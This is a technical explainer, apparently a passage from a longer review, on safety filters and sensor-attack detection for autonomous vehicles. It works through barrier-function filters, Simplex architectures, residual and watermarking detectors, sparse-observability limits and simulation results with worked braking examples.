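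With γ = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the limit is +2 m/s² at a gap of 60 m, so the requested acceleration passes unchanged. The limit falls to −1 m/s² at 50 m, which means gentle braking, and to −6 m/s² at 33.3 m. With γ = 10, the requested acceleration passes unchanged down to 36.0 m, as with the one-step check, but braking then has to increase abruptly. The choice of γ is therefore a choice between early, gentle interventions and late, sharp ones. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) proposes a filter that takes an existing safe set and lets the designer make this choice with a single parameter.

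Finding a suitable h is hard. The gap alone does not work because a command cannot immediately alter its rate of change, −v. The layer can construct h by simulating the fallback controller, but it must then also calculate how small changes in the present state would alter the simulated path. Singletary and colleagues avoided that calculation by blending the pilot's command with a fallback manoeuvre, whose weight rises to 1 as the margin falls to zero. This preserves the guarantee, unlike the blending on the small remote-controlled car, where the fallback never had more than about a fifth of the control.

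### How much freedom the engine keeps

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) simulates three methods: the one-step check, a barrier filter built from a fallback controller, and gatekeeper. Gatekeeper checks many possible times for switching to the fallback and lets the engine continue if at least one is safe.

In one test, a robot had to travel along a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback was to hide in a side pocket. In the other test, a car drove along a clear motorway lane with another vehicle in the next lane, and the fallback was to move to an empty lane further across. The table gives averages over five trials.

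| Method | Main controller in charge, corridor | Computing time, corridor | Main controller in charge, motorway | Computing time, motorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step check | 55.3% | 1.31 ms | 67.5% | 2.64 ms |
| Barrier filter | 28.8% | 10.33 ms | 60.8% | 27.90 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | 10.86 ms | 100% | 3.63 ms |

Only gatekeeper got the robot to its goal. The other two methods kept sending it back to the pocket, and on the motorway they started lane changes when the car would have been safe in its own lane. Kim and colleagues say this happens because the two methods test whether the fallback manoeuvre is safe soon, not whether the main controller's plan is safe.

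Gatekeeper's advantage is smaller if the engine may be compromised. The method needs a forecast of the engine's commands, up to ten seconds ahead in the corridor, and an intruder controlling the engine need not follow that forecast. The layer would therefore have to store the approved plan and carry it out itself. The one-step check needs only the command it has already received, so its guarantee does not depend on what the engine does next.

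### A proof about the wrong car

Suppose the range sensor reads 5 m too long. If the layer waits until the last moment that appears safe, it starts braking at a true gap of 28.3 m instead of 33.3 m. The car reaches the obstacle when it still needs 5 m to stop, so it hits at

√(2 × 6 × 5) ≈ 7.7 m/s

or about 28 km/h. The induction is still valid, but it applies to an imaginary car 5 m further back. The original speed makes no difference to the result, as long as the car needed more than 5 m to stop. Even a 1 m error gives an impact at about 3.5 m/s.

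If the designer knows that the range error can never exceed 5 m, the layer can add 5 m to every required gap. It would then allow the acceleration request only if the range reading were at least 41.0 m. This restores the proof, but only if the 5 m limit is correct.

### When the attacker controls the vehicle for a while

The one-step check assumes that the layer can block a bad command immediately. Some designs instead let compromised software drive for several cycles before a restart removes it. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) analyses both approaches in a single model. In this model, the control software is always in one of a few conditions, such as normal, corrupted, restarting or under a safety controller. The model includes how long the software can stay in each condition before the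 vehicle becomes unsafe.

In the simplest case, the vehicle keeps a reserve margin c. The attacker controls it for a time η, and recovery takes a further time τ. The vehicle stays safe if:

- no command can reduce the margin faster than c/η;
- the recovered controller rebuilds the margin at a rate of at least c/τ;
- once the margin is back to c, the controller keeps it there.

The attacker can then use up the reserve but no more, and the controller restores it before the next attack if attacks begin at least η + τ apart.

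In the braking car example, a delay increases the gap the car needs. If an attacker commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² for half a second, the car covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs another 36.75 m to stop, so the gap must be at least 47.0 m when the attack begins. Full braking keeps the margin constant without increasing it, so a second attack before the car stops could cause a crash. A car following a moving vehicle can recover its margin by dropping back.

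A further complication is that a command changes the speed first and the gap only afterwards. The full theorem therefore also tracks how fast the margin is changing. If the margin starts at c₀ or more, its rate of change starts at c₁ or more, and its second derivative is never below s, then after time t the margin is at least

c₀ + c₁t + ½st²

The theorem applies this bound to each condition. The result must never fall below zero, and the margin and its rate of change must both return to their starting levels by the end of recovery.

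Al Maruf and colleagues find suitable timings and a controller using sum-of-squares programming, which proves that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. The method requires the equations of motion and the safety limit to be polynomials.

In the car-following example, the controller updates every 0.1 seconds and the gap must stay above 2 (the model gives no units). The cars start from rest with a gap of 3, and the leading car accelerates steadily.

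| Design | Longest time under the attacker's control | Recovery | Largest loss of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic restart | 5 cycles | 5 cycles switched off | 0.115 |
| Dual-redundant: two controllers take turns, and each restarts while idle | 5 cycles | 5 cycles to switch | 0.115 |
| Periodic restart, then a safety controller | 3 cycles | 1 to restart, at least 1 under the safety controller | 0.132 |
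| Restart after a crash | 3 cycles | 1 to restart, at least 2 of normal control | 0.09 |
| Simplex (random failures only) | No fixed limit | Safety controller takes over if the gap falls below 2.9 or grows by less than 0.2 per second | 0.13 |

These results illustrate the method but are weak evidence for choosing between designs. The differences are small, and the Simplex test involved no attacker. The example is also easy, because even if an attacker held the throttle fully open throughout, the same equations would give a smallest gap of about 2.57. Resistance limits the following car's speed while the leading car keeps accelerating. Two of the designs also restart in a single cycle, or 0.1 seconds, but Guardauto took 4.64 seconds to start a backup component from scratch.

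The model excludes sensor spoofing, jamming and physical damage. The extended proof therefore covers temporary loss of control, but still assumes that the controller reads the true state after it recovers.

### Does the proof only move the trust?

These proofs still require trust, but in the model, the state estimate and the brakes instead of the autonomy engine. Abdi and colleagues list nine assumptions behind their guarantee, including that the safety controller and decision module are free of faults.

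The F-16 tests show how a vehicle's behaviour can differ from its model. Singletary and colleagues modelled the aircraft as a single point and ignored the wind. In the model, keeping the commanded load factor (the g-force from a manoeuvre) between 0.2 and 4 g also keeps the actual load factor within those limits. When the pilot deliberately pulled too hard, the commands stayed within the limits, but the measured load factor exceeded them by fractions of a g. They attribute this to the delay between a command and the aircraft's response, which the model simplifies. They counted all 14 tests as successful, which is reasonable for such a small excess, though a similar error would matter more at the edge of a cliff.

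The proof relies on assumptions that are easier to check than a neural network. Engineers can measure a car's braking on a test track, but they cannot test a network on every scene it might meet. The proof also converts each uncertainty into a distance. If a wet road reduces braking from 6 to 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. A layer that assumed dry-road braking could let it hit the obstacle at about 8.2 m/s. A layer that assumed 5 m/s² would allow the acceleration request only above 42.8 m, or 47.8 m with the allowance for range error. The larger distance is almost 12 m more than the original 36.0 m, so the protection reduces performance somewhat.

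The methods for computing the check have versions with such allowances. Hobbs and colleagues describe a barrier inequality that must hold for every disturbance within a stated limit. *Sandboxing Controllers* lists variants of Simplex that tolerate model errors or limited network delays. All depend on the stated limit being correct. Musau and colleagues, for instance, assume that an opposing car will keep its speed and direction for a short time, which is wrong if its driver brakes hard.

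*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, says that a safety filter needs up-to-date state estimates with justified limits on their error, corrective actions that the vehicle can perform, and a fallback in case the optimisation fails. Engineers can test the corrective actions and the fallback in advance, but the error limits are harder to justify. Tests can establish how large a working range sensor's error usually is, but an attacker can choose the size of the error. The limit must then cover the largest error that an attacker could introduce without the layer detecting it.

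## Proofs about detecting false sensor data

A layer on the sensor path can limit how far a reading may stray from the truth before an alarm sounds. The limit cannot be zero, because the layer has to tolerate ordinary sensor noise. The proofs show how much harm is possible below the limit, and how many sensors can be false before the layer can no longer determine the vehicle's true state.

### Testing the residual

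The layer first predicts each reading from a model of the vehicle. If the gap was 50 m and the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the reading a tenth of a second later should be 48 m. If the sensor reports 49 m, the residual is 1 m, and the layer must check whether ordinary noise could explain it.

The chi-squared test judges each set of readings separately. It calculates

z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r

where r is the list of residuals and Σ is their covariance, which describes how much they normally vary, separately and together. If z exceeds a threshold, the layer raises an alarm. For a single sensor, z = (r/σ)², where σ is the residual's standard deviation.

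The threshold determines the false-alarm rate, which *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) defines as the expected share of readings that trigger an alarm when there is no attack. Suppose σ is 0.2 m and the noise follows a normal distribution. A threshold of 9.55 flags residuals above 0.62 m and gives a false-alarm rate of 0.002. At ten readings a second, that is one false alarm every 50 seconds on average. To reduce false alarms to one an hour, the designer has to raise the threshold to about 17.6, which flags only residuals above 0.84 m.

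The cumulative-sum test adds up residuals over time, so it can catch a smaller error that persists. Ghafouri and Koutsoukos (2016), in *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks*, use it for vehicles approaching a junction. In its simplest form, the running sum after reading k is

Cₖ = max(0, Cₖ₋₁ + |rₖ| − b)

The layer subtracts a constant b from the size of each residual, adds the result to a running sum, and keeps the sum from falling below zero. It raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. The designer chooses b so that the sum tends to fall in normal driving.

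In this example, b = 0.5 m, the threshold is 2 m, and there are ten readings a second with no noise. A steady residual of 1 m adds 0.5 m to the sum at each reading, so the sum goes 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and triggers the alarm at the fifth reading. A steady residual of 0.4 m never triggers it, because the sum stays at zero. The table shows how the threshold changes the delay.

| Steady residual | Threshold 1 m | Threshold 2 m | Threshold 4 m |
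|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| 0.6 m | 1.1 s | 2.1 s | 4.1 s |
| 1 m | 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 0.9 s |
| 3 m | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.2 s |

A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. For example, a single noisy reading with a residual of 1.6 m would trigger the alarm at a threshold of 1 m but not at 2 m. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) gives a procedure for choosing the settings of both tests from the false-alarm rate the designer will accept.

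The 0.4 m error is an undetected bias, meaning a false shift too small for the monitor to flag. If the range sensor reads 0.4 m too long, the car in the braking example hits the obstacle at √(2 × 6 × 0.4) ≈ 2.2 m/s, or about 8 km/h.

An error that the test catches can also cause a crash if the alarm comes too late. If a 1 m error appears just before the car has to brake, the layer starts braking a twentieth of a second late. The alarm comes half a second after the error appears, too late to prevent an impact at about 3.5 m/s. The layer can allow for both kinds of error by adding 2.5 m to every required gap, because the test flags any larger residual at once. At 20 m/s, the car would then brake at 35.8 m instead of 33.3 m. The proofs about blocking unsafe commands need an error limit like this 2.5 m.

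### When false data shift the prediction

The 2.5 m limit holds only if the prediction is correct. A layer usually bases its predictions on earlier readings, so false data can corrupt both the prediction and the reading it is compared with.

Many layers estimate the vehicle's state with a Kalman filter, which predicts the state and then corrects it by a fraction of each residual. In *Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles via Linear Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking*, Porter, Dey and colleagues (2020) write the error of a similar estimator as an equation that directly includes the false part of each reading.

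Suppose the fraction is one fifth and the range sensor suddenly reads 1 m too long. The first residual is 1 m, but the estimate then moves 0.2 m towards the false reading, so the second residual is 0.8 m and the third 0.64 m. The cumulative sum peaks at 0.95 m and then falls, so the alarm never sounds. After one second, the estimated gap is about 0.9 m too long. With an independent prediction, the same error triggered the alarm at the fifth reading.

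In Ghafouri and Koutsoukos's design, each prediction starts from the last reported reading, so small errors can accumulate. But as long as the test's sum stays at or below 2 m, the residuals over n readings cannot add up to more than 2 + 0.5n metres. If the layer knows the car's speed exactly and the first reading was correct, the same limit applies to the range error, which can be at most 7 m after one second and 52 m after ten.

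A designer might accept an extra 7 m of gap but probably not an extra 52 m, so a useful guarantee also needs a limit on how long the false data last. Ghafouri and Koutsoukos assume that an attack lasts no longer than a car takes to cross the junction, and that the car's initial position is correct. Their layer then keeps the set of all positions consistent with the readings and commands so far, and allows only speeds that are safe at every position in the set. A higher alarm threshold makes the set larger, so the layer must restrict the cars more.

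An attacker who knows a detector's threshold can generally cause harm while staying below it. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* bounds this harm for a chi-squared test by calculating an ellipsoid that contains every state such an attack could produce. The calculation uses the vehicle's dynamics, the noise and the false-alarm rate. If the ellipsoid contains no unsafe state, no undetected attack of the modelled kind can put the vehicle in one. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the ellipsoid may be larger than the set of states the attack can actually reach.

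### Watermarking the commands

Residual tests can also miss an attacker who knows the model and the commands. The attacker could supply readings that describe plausible motion with realistic noise, so every residual would look normal even though the real vehicle is somewhere else.

Watermarking makes such readings harder to produce. The controller adds a small random signal to its commands and keeps the signal's values secret. The signal moves the vehicle slightly, and this movement shows up in true readings but not in readings from a recording or an outside simulation.

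Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, analyse the simplest case, in which a single number x describes the vehicle:

next x = ax + b(command + e) + w

Here e is the watermark, w is random disturbance, and a and b are known constants. The controller subtracts what it expected from each reading and checks the variance of the remainder in two ways:

- After subtracting the watermark's effect as well, the variance should equal that of the disturbance alone.
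- Without subtracting the watermark's effect, the variance should equal that of the disturbance plus the watermark's contribution.

Suppose the disturbance has a variance of 1 and the watermark contributes 0.25. True readings give 1 on the first check and 1.25 on the second. Fabricated readings with realistic noise but no echo of the watermark give 1.25 and 1, so they fail both. Adding more noise to the fabricated readings brings the second figure up to 1.25 but raises the first to 1.5.

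Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that if false readings pass both checks in the long run, the distortion they add at each step has an average power of zero. This holds even if every sensor is compromised, as long as the controller and actuators are not, the model is linear and correct, and the communication network is secure.

The result is weaker for a vehicle's position. A single jump, however large, does not change an average over infinite time. If a is between −1 and 1, the effect of a jump on later readings dies away, and the authors prove that the reported state is also correct on average. A car's position corresponds to a = 1 because it does not return to its old value by itself, so a one-time jump of 5 m could leave the reported position permanently wrong by 5 m. A test over a short period might catch the jump when it happens, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

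Practical versions therefore use short periods. Porter and colleagues compare each residual with the watermark from a few steps earlier, because a steering command takes time to affect a car's position. They also let the model change over time, since a fixed linear model suits constant speed and a constant turning radius but not lane changes. They tested the method against replayed readings on a simulated car and a one-tenth-scale rover, with a false-alarm rate of 0.002. They note that noise makes it impossible to detect every intermittent attack.

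Watermarking also disturbs the vehicle all the time. In the example above, it increases the variance of the vehicle's motion by 25%, or its typical deviation by about 12%. A weaker watermark would disturb the vehicle less but take longer to detect in the readings. *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests* (2019) shows that persistent disturbances can make the tests less accurate, so a drone's designer may need to include steady wind in the model.

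### How many false sensors a layer can tolerate

A vehicle with several sensors can compare their readings. Suppose three range sensors report 50, 50 and 60 m, and one of them gives false readings. The median is 50 m. With only one false sensor, the median always equals one of the other two readings or lies between them, so its error is no larger than the larger of their errors. With two false sensors, this guarantee no longer holds. If both report 60 m, the median is 60 m even when the true distance is 50 m.

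The vehicle's own motion can help in that case. *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that predicts where a robot should be from its previous state and its commands, then compares each sensor with the prediction. Two false sensors that agree with each other will still disagree with the prediction. If all three sensors agree with one another but not with the prediction, an actuator is probably at fault. The method needs at least one true sensor, a correct model, and normally distributed noise of known size. It also needs a sound estimate of the previous state, so the shifted predictions described above can affect it.

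Voting works only when sensors measure the same thing. A more general theorem covers vehicles whose sensors measure different things, such as position and speed. It relies on observability, which means that a series of readings is enough to determine the vehicle's state. A vehicle is k-sparse observable if this remains true after removing any k sensors. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) state in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* that with up to s false sensors, the readings determine the true state if and only if the vehicle is 2s-sparse observable.

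The factor of two arises because two candidate states may each imply a different set of false sensors. Suppose two states could each explain the readings, with at most s sensors false in each case. Setting aside both groups of suspect sensors removes at most 2s, and the remaining readings are consistent with both states. If the remaining sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same.

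Suppose that, apart from some set of 2s sensors, all the sensors would give the same readings in two different states. An attacker could make half of those 2s sensors give readings that fit one state while the other half correctly report the other. No calculation could then determine which half was false.

For the braking car, the state is the gap and the speed. With three range sensors, removing any two leaves one, which gives the gap directly and the speed from successive readings, so the layer can recover the state when one sensor is false. With two range sensors and ten speed sensors, the layer cannot do this, even though the car has four times as many sensors. Removing both range sensors leaves no way to determine the gap, so a single false range sensor is enough to make the gap ambiguous.

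*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) shows that the true state can never be recovered if half or more of the sensors are false. Detecting an attack is easier than correcting for it and requires only s-sparse observability. For example, if two range sensors disagree, the system can detect that something is wrong but can't tell which sensor is at fault.

The theorem holds even if the attacker knows the vehicle's state, the model and the defence, and can report any values. But it requires that the model be linear and exactly correct, that the same sensors remain false throughout, and that the designer know the maximum number of false sensors. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) notes that the condition gives exact recovery only when there is no noise in the sensors or in the vehicle's motion. With noise, the layer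 can at best approximate the state.

Finding the state can also take a lot of computing, because the direct method tries every possible combination of false sensors. Three false sensors out of eight give 56 combinations, and five out of twenty give 15,504. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) extends the condition to vehicles whose actuators may also be compromised. The limit of half the sensors still applies, but on some vehicles the layer can recover the state even if every actuator is compromised.

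### Staying safe when the state is uncertain

A layer may not need to determine the true state if it can find a command that is safe for every possible state. For example, if the gap could be either 45 m or 50 m, the car can behave as if the gap were 45 m.

Tan, Ong and colleagues use this idea for vehicles that do not meet the 2s condition. They calculate every state that could explain the readings and require the command to satisfy the barrier inequality for all of them. Their simulated vehicle moves on a flat surface and has eight sensors, two each for position and speed in each of two directions. Three of them give false readings. The layer finds four plausible states and cannot determine which is real, but it keeps all four inside the permitted square.

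Tan and colleagues can also guarantee, before the vehicle sets off, that it will stay within a speed limit even if one of its sensors is false, because the layer can work out the speed from the position sensors as well as from the speed sensors. They cannot guarantee a limit on position in the same way, because two position sensors that disagree leave the position ambiguous. A third position sensor in each direction would remove the ambiguity.

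In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) also account for sensor noise of limited size. For each combination of sensors that might be free of false data, the filter calculates the smallest amount of noise that could explain the readings. If this exceeds the known limit, the filter rejects the combination. Otherwise, it surrounds the calculated state with a region large enough to cover the noise and tightens the barrier inequality to match. In simulation and on a real drone, the filter brought the vehicle back inside its boundary after false position data had led it out.

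*Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to vehicles with more complicated dynamics, again by enclosing the plausible states in a set of balls.

The guarantee in *Secure Safety Filter* holds only if there is always a command that satisfies every condition, which is difficult to verify in advance. Suppose a drone in a corridor has two plausible states: near the left wall and moving left, or near the right wall and moving right. Steering away from one wall would mean steering towards the other. The drone in the tests switched to a zero-velocity command when the filter found no solution, which works only if the drone has room to stop.

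Another approach starts from a list of sensor faults or attacks that the designer considers possible, where each entry is a set of sensors that may give false readings together. For each entry, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems*, run a Kalman filter that ignores the sensors in that entry. If the actual fault or attack is on the list, at least one filter uses only true readings. The layer looks for a command that satisfies the barrier inequality for every filter's estimate, so it does not need to identify which filter has only true readings.

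If no such command exists, the layer must eliminate some estimates. For each pair of entries, it runs another filter that ignores the sensors in either entry. When two estimates conflict, the layer compares each with the estimate from the filter for that pair and discards any that is too far from it. The estimate based only on true readings should stay close, because the pair's filter also uses only true readings.

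This method needs a complete list. It also needs enough sensors to estimate the state after removing those in any two entries, a requirement similar to the 2s condition. The number of filters grows from 15 for five entries to 55 for ten. Zhang and colleagues represent the barrier function with a neural network and train it to meet the conditions for safety. They guarantee that the vehicle stays safe with at least a chosen probability, provided the trained function meets those conditions and the filters' errors stay within their limits.

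*Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems* (2022) similarly removes conflicting sensors and limits the remaining error in the state estimate. It then restricts how far the layer may alter a command, so the result stays close to the command appropriate for the true state.

### Proving that a compromised sensor makes no difference

The methods described so far try to detect or tolerate false data while the vehicle is moving. Xiang, Fulton and Chong (2021), in *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, instead analyze the design in advance to determine whether compromised sensors can make the vehicle unsafe. They compare two versions of the vehicle's control program, the original and one in which the compromised sensors can report any value. The design is "robustly safe" if the second version is safe whenever the original is.

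In one of Xiang and colleagues' examples, a car may accelerate towards an obstacle only if it passes the one-step check. For the braking car at 20 m/s, that check requires a gap of more than 36.0 m. If a compromised sensor reports 10 m/s instead, the required gap falls to 9.7 m, which is far too short for the car to stop in. A design with one speed sensor is therefore not robustly safe. Xiang and colleagues prove that a design with three speed sensors and a majority vote is robustly safe if at most one sensor is compromised.

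They prove the same for an anti-lock braking system with three wheel-speed sensors. In that model, uncompromised sensors agree exactly. The voting rule uses the first sensor's value if it equals either of the others, and otherwise uses the second sensor's value. With real noise, two uncompromised sensors would rarely give identical values, so the rule would often use the second sensor even if it was the compromised one. Taking the median would avoid this.

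The method's main advantage is that it does not require proving the original design safe. Xiang and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Its MCAS software pushed the aircraft's nose down based on a single angle-of-attack sensor, and false readings from a failed sensor contributed to two fatal crashes. Proving the whole aircraft safe is beyond current techniques, so the model leaves out the details of its flight. The original design is not robustly safe. Boeing's proposed fix compares the aircraft's two sensors, and the model replaces the reading with zero if they disagree. Xiang and colleagues conclude that, with this fix, one compromised sensor cannot change whether the aircraft is safe.

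Such a conclusion holds only if the aircraft can fly safely with an input of zero, because a compromised sensor could still cause a disagreement and so replace a true reading with zero. The definition is also not useful for a design that is unsafe to begin with. A car that crashes even when all its sensors are correct counts as robustly safe, because the definition requires only that an attack cannot make a safe design unsafe.

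The method can also show that a sensor has no influence on a critical part of the vehicle. Xiang and colleagues prove that a compromised cabin thermometer cannot change their model car's speed. They run two copies of the program in a theorem prover, one with a true thermometer and one with a false one, and show that the speeds remain equal after every control cycle. The proof assumes that both copies make the same driving decisions and that their control cycles last equally long, so it does not cover a false reading that slows down the computer and delays the next braking command.

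## Simulations with injected faults

Researchers have mostly used simulators to test how resilience layers behave when connected to complete driving software, which proofs about the layers don't establish. Layers built to catch one type of failure prevented the collisions that failure would have caused, but usually by ending the journey. A broader layer helped cars finish more journeys but prevented only about half of the collisions.

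### Where to put the fault

Fault injection can target any part of the control loop. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) points out that earlier studies often corrupted a single sensor, which makes their results hard to generalise. It instead injects six types of error into the output of perception. The planner receives the same false information whether the cause was a dirty lens, a programming error or a badly trained network, so one test can represent many causes.

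Other researchers inject the fault later in the loop. They have replaced a car's driving commands, changed its route or disabled a robot's wheels.

### A detector with a known limit

Perception Simplex depends on an obstacle detector whose failures engineers can predict. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analysed Depth Clustering, an existing LiDAR algorithm that uses no machine learning. The LiDAR's lasers are stacked vertically. For each direction, the algorithm starts with the lowest beam, which has to hit the road, and works upwards, calculating the slope between each point and the next. The slope is near 0° on a flat road and near 90° on the back of a lorry. The algorithm marks an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10°.

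Because the beam angles are fixed, Bansal and colleagues could calculate how tall an obstacle must be at each distance for the algorithm to register it. The exact minimum jumps up and down as the top of the obstacle falls between beams, so they drew a straight line above all the jumps. The algorithm always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the LiDAR and the algorithm's settings. The layer does not have to identify the obstacle, because a car can avoid a lorry without recognising it as one. It needs only the distance and the line on the road that the car must not cross. The guarantee requires a strict limit only on overestimates of the distance, since underestimates merely cause needless braking.

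The detection limit also gives a speed limit. If a is the braking deceleration, L the longest computing delay and D the detection distance minus a small margin, the car can always stop in time below

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

For a simulated car with a = 7.5 m/s² and L = 0.01 s, Bansal and colleagues obtained a speed limit of 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. This corresponds to a D of about 21 m, so the guarantee for the back of a saloon car, which they took as 0.75 m high, covers only about a fifth of the LiDAR's 100 m range. The 10-millisecond delay looks too short, because their measurements show that obstacle detection and fault handling could together take 48 milliseconds. That would lower the limit to about 17.4 m/s.

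They also checked the detector on recordings from Waymo's cars. In 16 clear-weather scenes, 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a risk of collision, and an automatic comparison flagged 163 of them as missed. The researchers inspected these by hand and found no true misses, attributing 153 to labels that did not fit the real obstacle and 10 to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split in two. The result supports the detection limit in clear weather, although the researchers were judging their own algorithm's apparent misses, and the total includes repeat counts of the same vehicles in successive frames.

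Bad weather sharply reduces the guarantee. The researchers' rule of thumb is that haze cuts a LiDAR's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. In haze, the simulated car's LiDAR would have a range of 10 m, and the car's speed limit would be about 12 m/s. In dense fog, the range would be 1 m, and the guarantee would not apply at any speed because the lowest beam reaches the road 3.9 m from the sensor.

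### Braking for a missed obstacle

In the simulations, the safety layer ran alongside Apollo 5.0, an open-source driving system from Baidu. The layer compared its own list of obstacles with Apollo's. If Apollo had missed an obstacle that the car could hit within the time it needed to stop, the layer braked fully.

Each run started with the car 10 to 100 m behind a stationary vehicle, at 5 to 40 m/s. Bansal and colleagues deleted the stationary vehicle from Apollo's list and compared the outcome with runs in which the car braked fully from the start. In a third set, Apollo drove without a fault or a resilience layer. The three sets totaled 2,400 runs.

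At 5, 10 and 15 m/s, all below the calculated limit, the layer did as well as immediate braking. The car hit the obstacle only when it had started too close to stop. Above the limit, the car collided more often than with immediate braking. It still stopped in time in some cases, partly because the layer had braked early for obstacles that did not exist.

The layer corrects only missed obstacles. If a deer jumps into the road and Apollo does not detect it, the layer brakes. If Apollo then detects the deer, the layer releases the brakes, even if Apollo still hits it. Bansal and colleagues defend this by arguing that hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another car, and that the layer cannot determine which is worse.

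### What the layer may take from the learned driver

The layer in Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may brake for a vehicle parked beside the car's path. The learned software usually detects lanes, but safety standards generally prohibit a safety layer from relying on unverified software. In Synergistic Simplex, Bansal and colleagues work out when an exception is acceptable and let information flow both ways between the layer and the learned software.

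When the layer rejects a command, it sends the learned driver the limits that the command broke, such as the position of an obstacle the driver missed, so that the driver can compute a new command. If the new command also fails the check, the layer brakes. According to the first theorem, the resulting action is always safe, because it has either passed the check or come from the verified fallback. The proof assumes that the vehicle's state does not change during this exchange, so a real car would need extra distance to allow for the second computation.

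The other three theorems cover information that passes from the learned driver to the layer. Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a network in which each arrow shows how a fault in one function can spread to another. A learned output falls into one of three groups, depending on how it relates to the learned obstacle detector:

- **Independent outputs**, such as lane positions, neither feed the obstacle detector nor depend on it. The layer may use them. If only the obstacle detector fails, the original guarantee still holds.
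- **Upstream outputs** feed the obstacle detector. The layer may not use them. If a program that cleans up camera images fails, for example, the learned detector could miss a lorry, and a layer that used the same images could miss it too.
- **Downstream outputs**, such as a planned path, depend on the obstacle detector. The researchers exclude them because they would create a loop that the model does not cover.

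The remaining theorem gives the price of using lane positions. Suppose lane detection and obstacle detection both fail. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault makes the car's plan unsafe, f₂ the same probability for the obstacle fault without any protection, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault corrupts the safety layer. The probability of an unsafe plan is then:

- without a layer: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂
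- with Perception Simplex: f₁
- with Synergistic Simplex: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

If f₁ is 0.1, f₂ is 0.5 and f₃ is 0.2, the risk is 0.55 for a car without a layer, 0.10 for the one-way design and 0.19 for the two-way design. In this example, the two-way design has almost twice the risk of the one-way design, but still much less than a car without a layer.

How often both fail together therefore matters a great deal. In the tested system, one neural network produced the lane positions and the obstacle list from the same camera and LiDAR data. Bansal and colleagues count the two outputs as independent because neither is calculated from the other, but glare or an unfamiliar road surface could corrupt both. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026), a position paper, warns that separate boxes in a Simplex diagram do not establish independence. It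 recommends that designers also analyse shared sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory.

### Stopping, or getting past

Bansal and colleagues tested the layer's use of lane positions in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a learned driver called TransFuser++. They recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with a parked obstacle present, so the car drove as if the obstacle did not exist. The obstacle stood either in the car's lane or in the next lane, close to the dividing line. With lane information, the layer braked for obstacles in the car's own lane, released the throttle for those in the next lane, and ignored the rest. They ran each combination ten times, for 60 runs in all.

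| Design | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.53 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.30 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.14 s |

No design hit the obstacle in the next lane. Lane information prevented most of the needless stops, but even the successful journeys took almost 50% longer than those without a resilience layer. The zeros for the obstacle in the car's own lane are partly due to the test rules, which ended each run when the car stopped completely.

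TransFuser++ cannot accept limits from outside, so the researchers tested the link from the layer to the planner separately, using a different planner in the nuPlan simulator. No single car has used both links. In 29 of 39 runs (74%), the planner changed lanes before the layer had to brake, and the car got past the missed obstacle. The researchers compared this figure with the CARLA runs, not with the same planner under Perception Simplex, so the link's own contribution is unknown.

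All these results assume that every sensor works, that obstacles stand still and that lane detection is correct. The guarantee also covers obstacles moving away from the car, which makes it useful on a motorway with separated carriageways, but it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

### When the driver makes its own mistakes

*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) ran three end-to-end drivers on 240 difficult CARLA routes and relied on the drivers' own mistakes instead of injecting faults. In an end-to-end driver, a single neural network turns sensor data into a planned path.

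Argus predicts the movement of the car and everything around it for the next three seconds. It checks for three hazards: a collision, a missed stop signal and a car stuck in a dangerous place. It takes control for either of the first two only if several of its last five checks raised a warning, which filters out brief false alarms. It returns control after 20 checks in a row without a hazard. Its fallback can plan a path around an obstacle and adjust the car's speed to the traffic ahead, so it does not have to stop every time.

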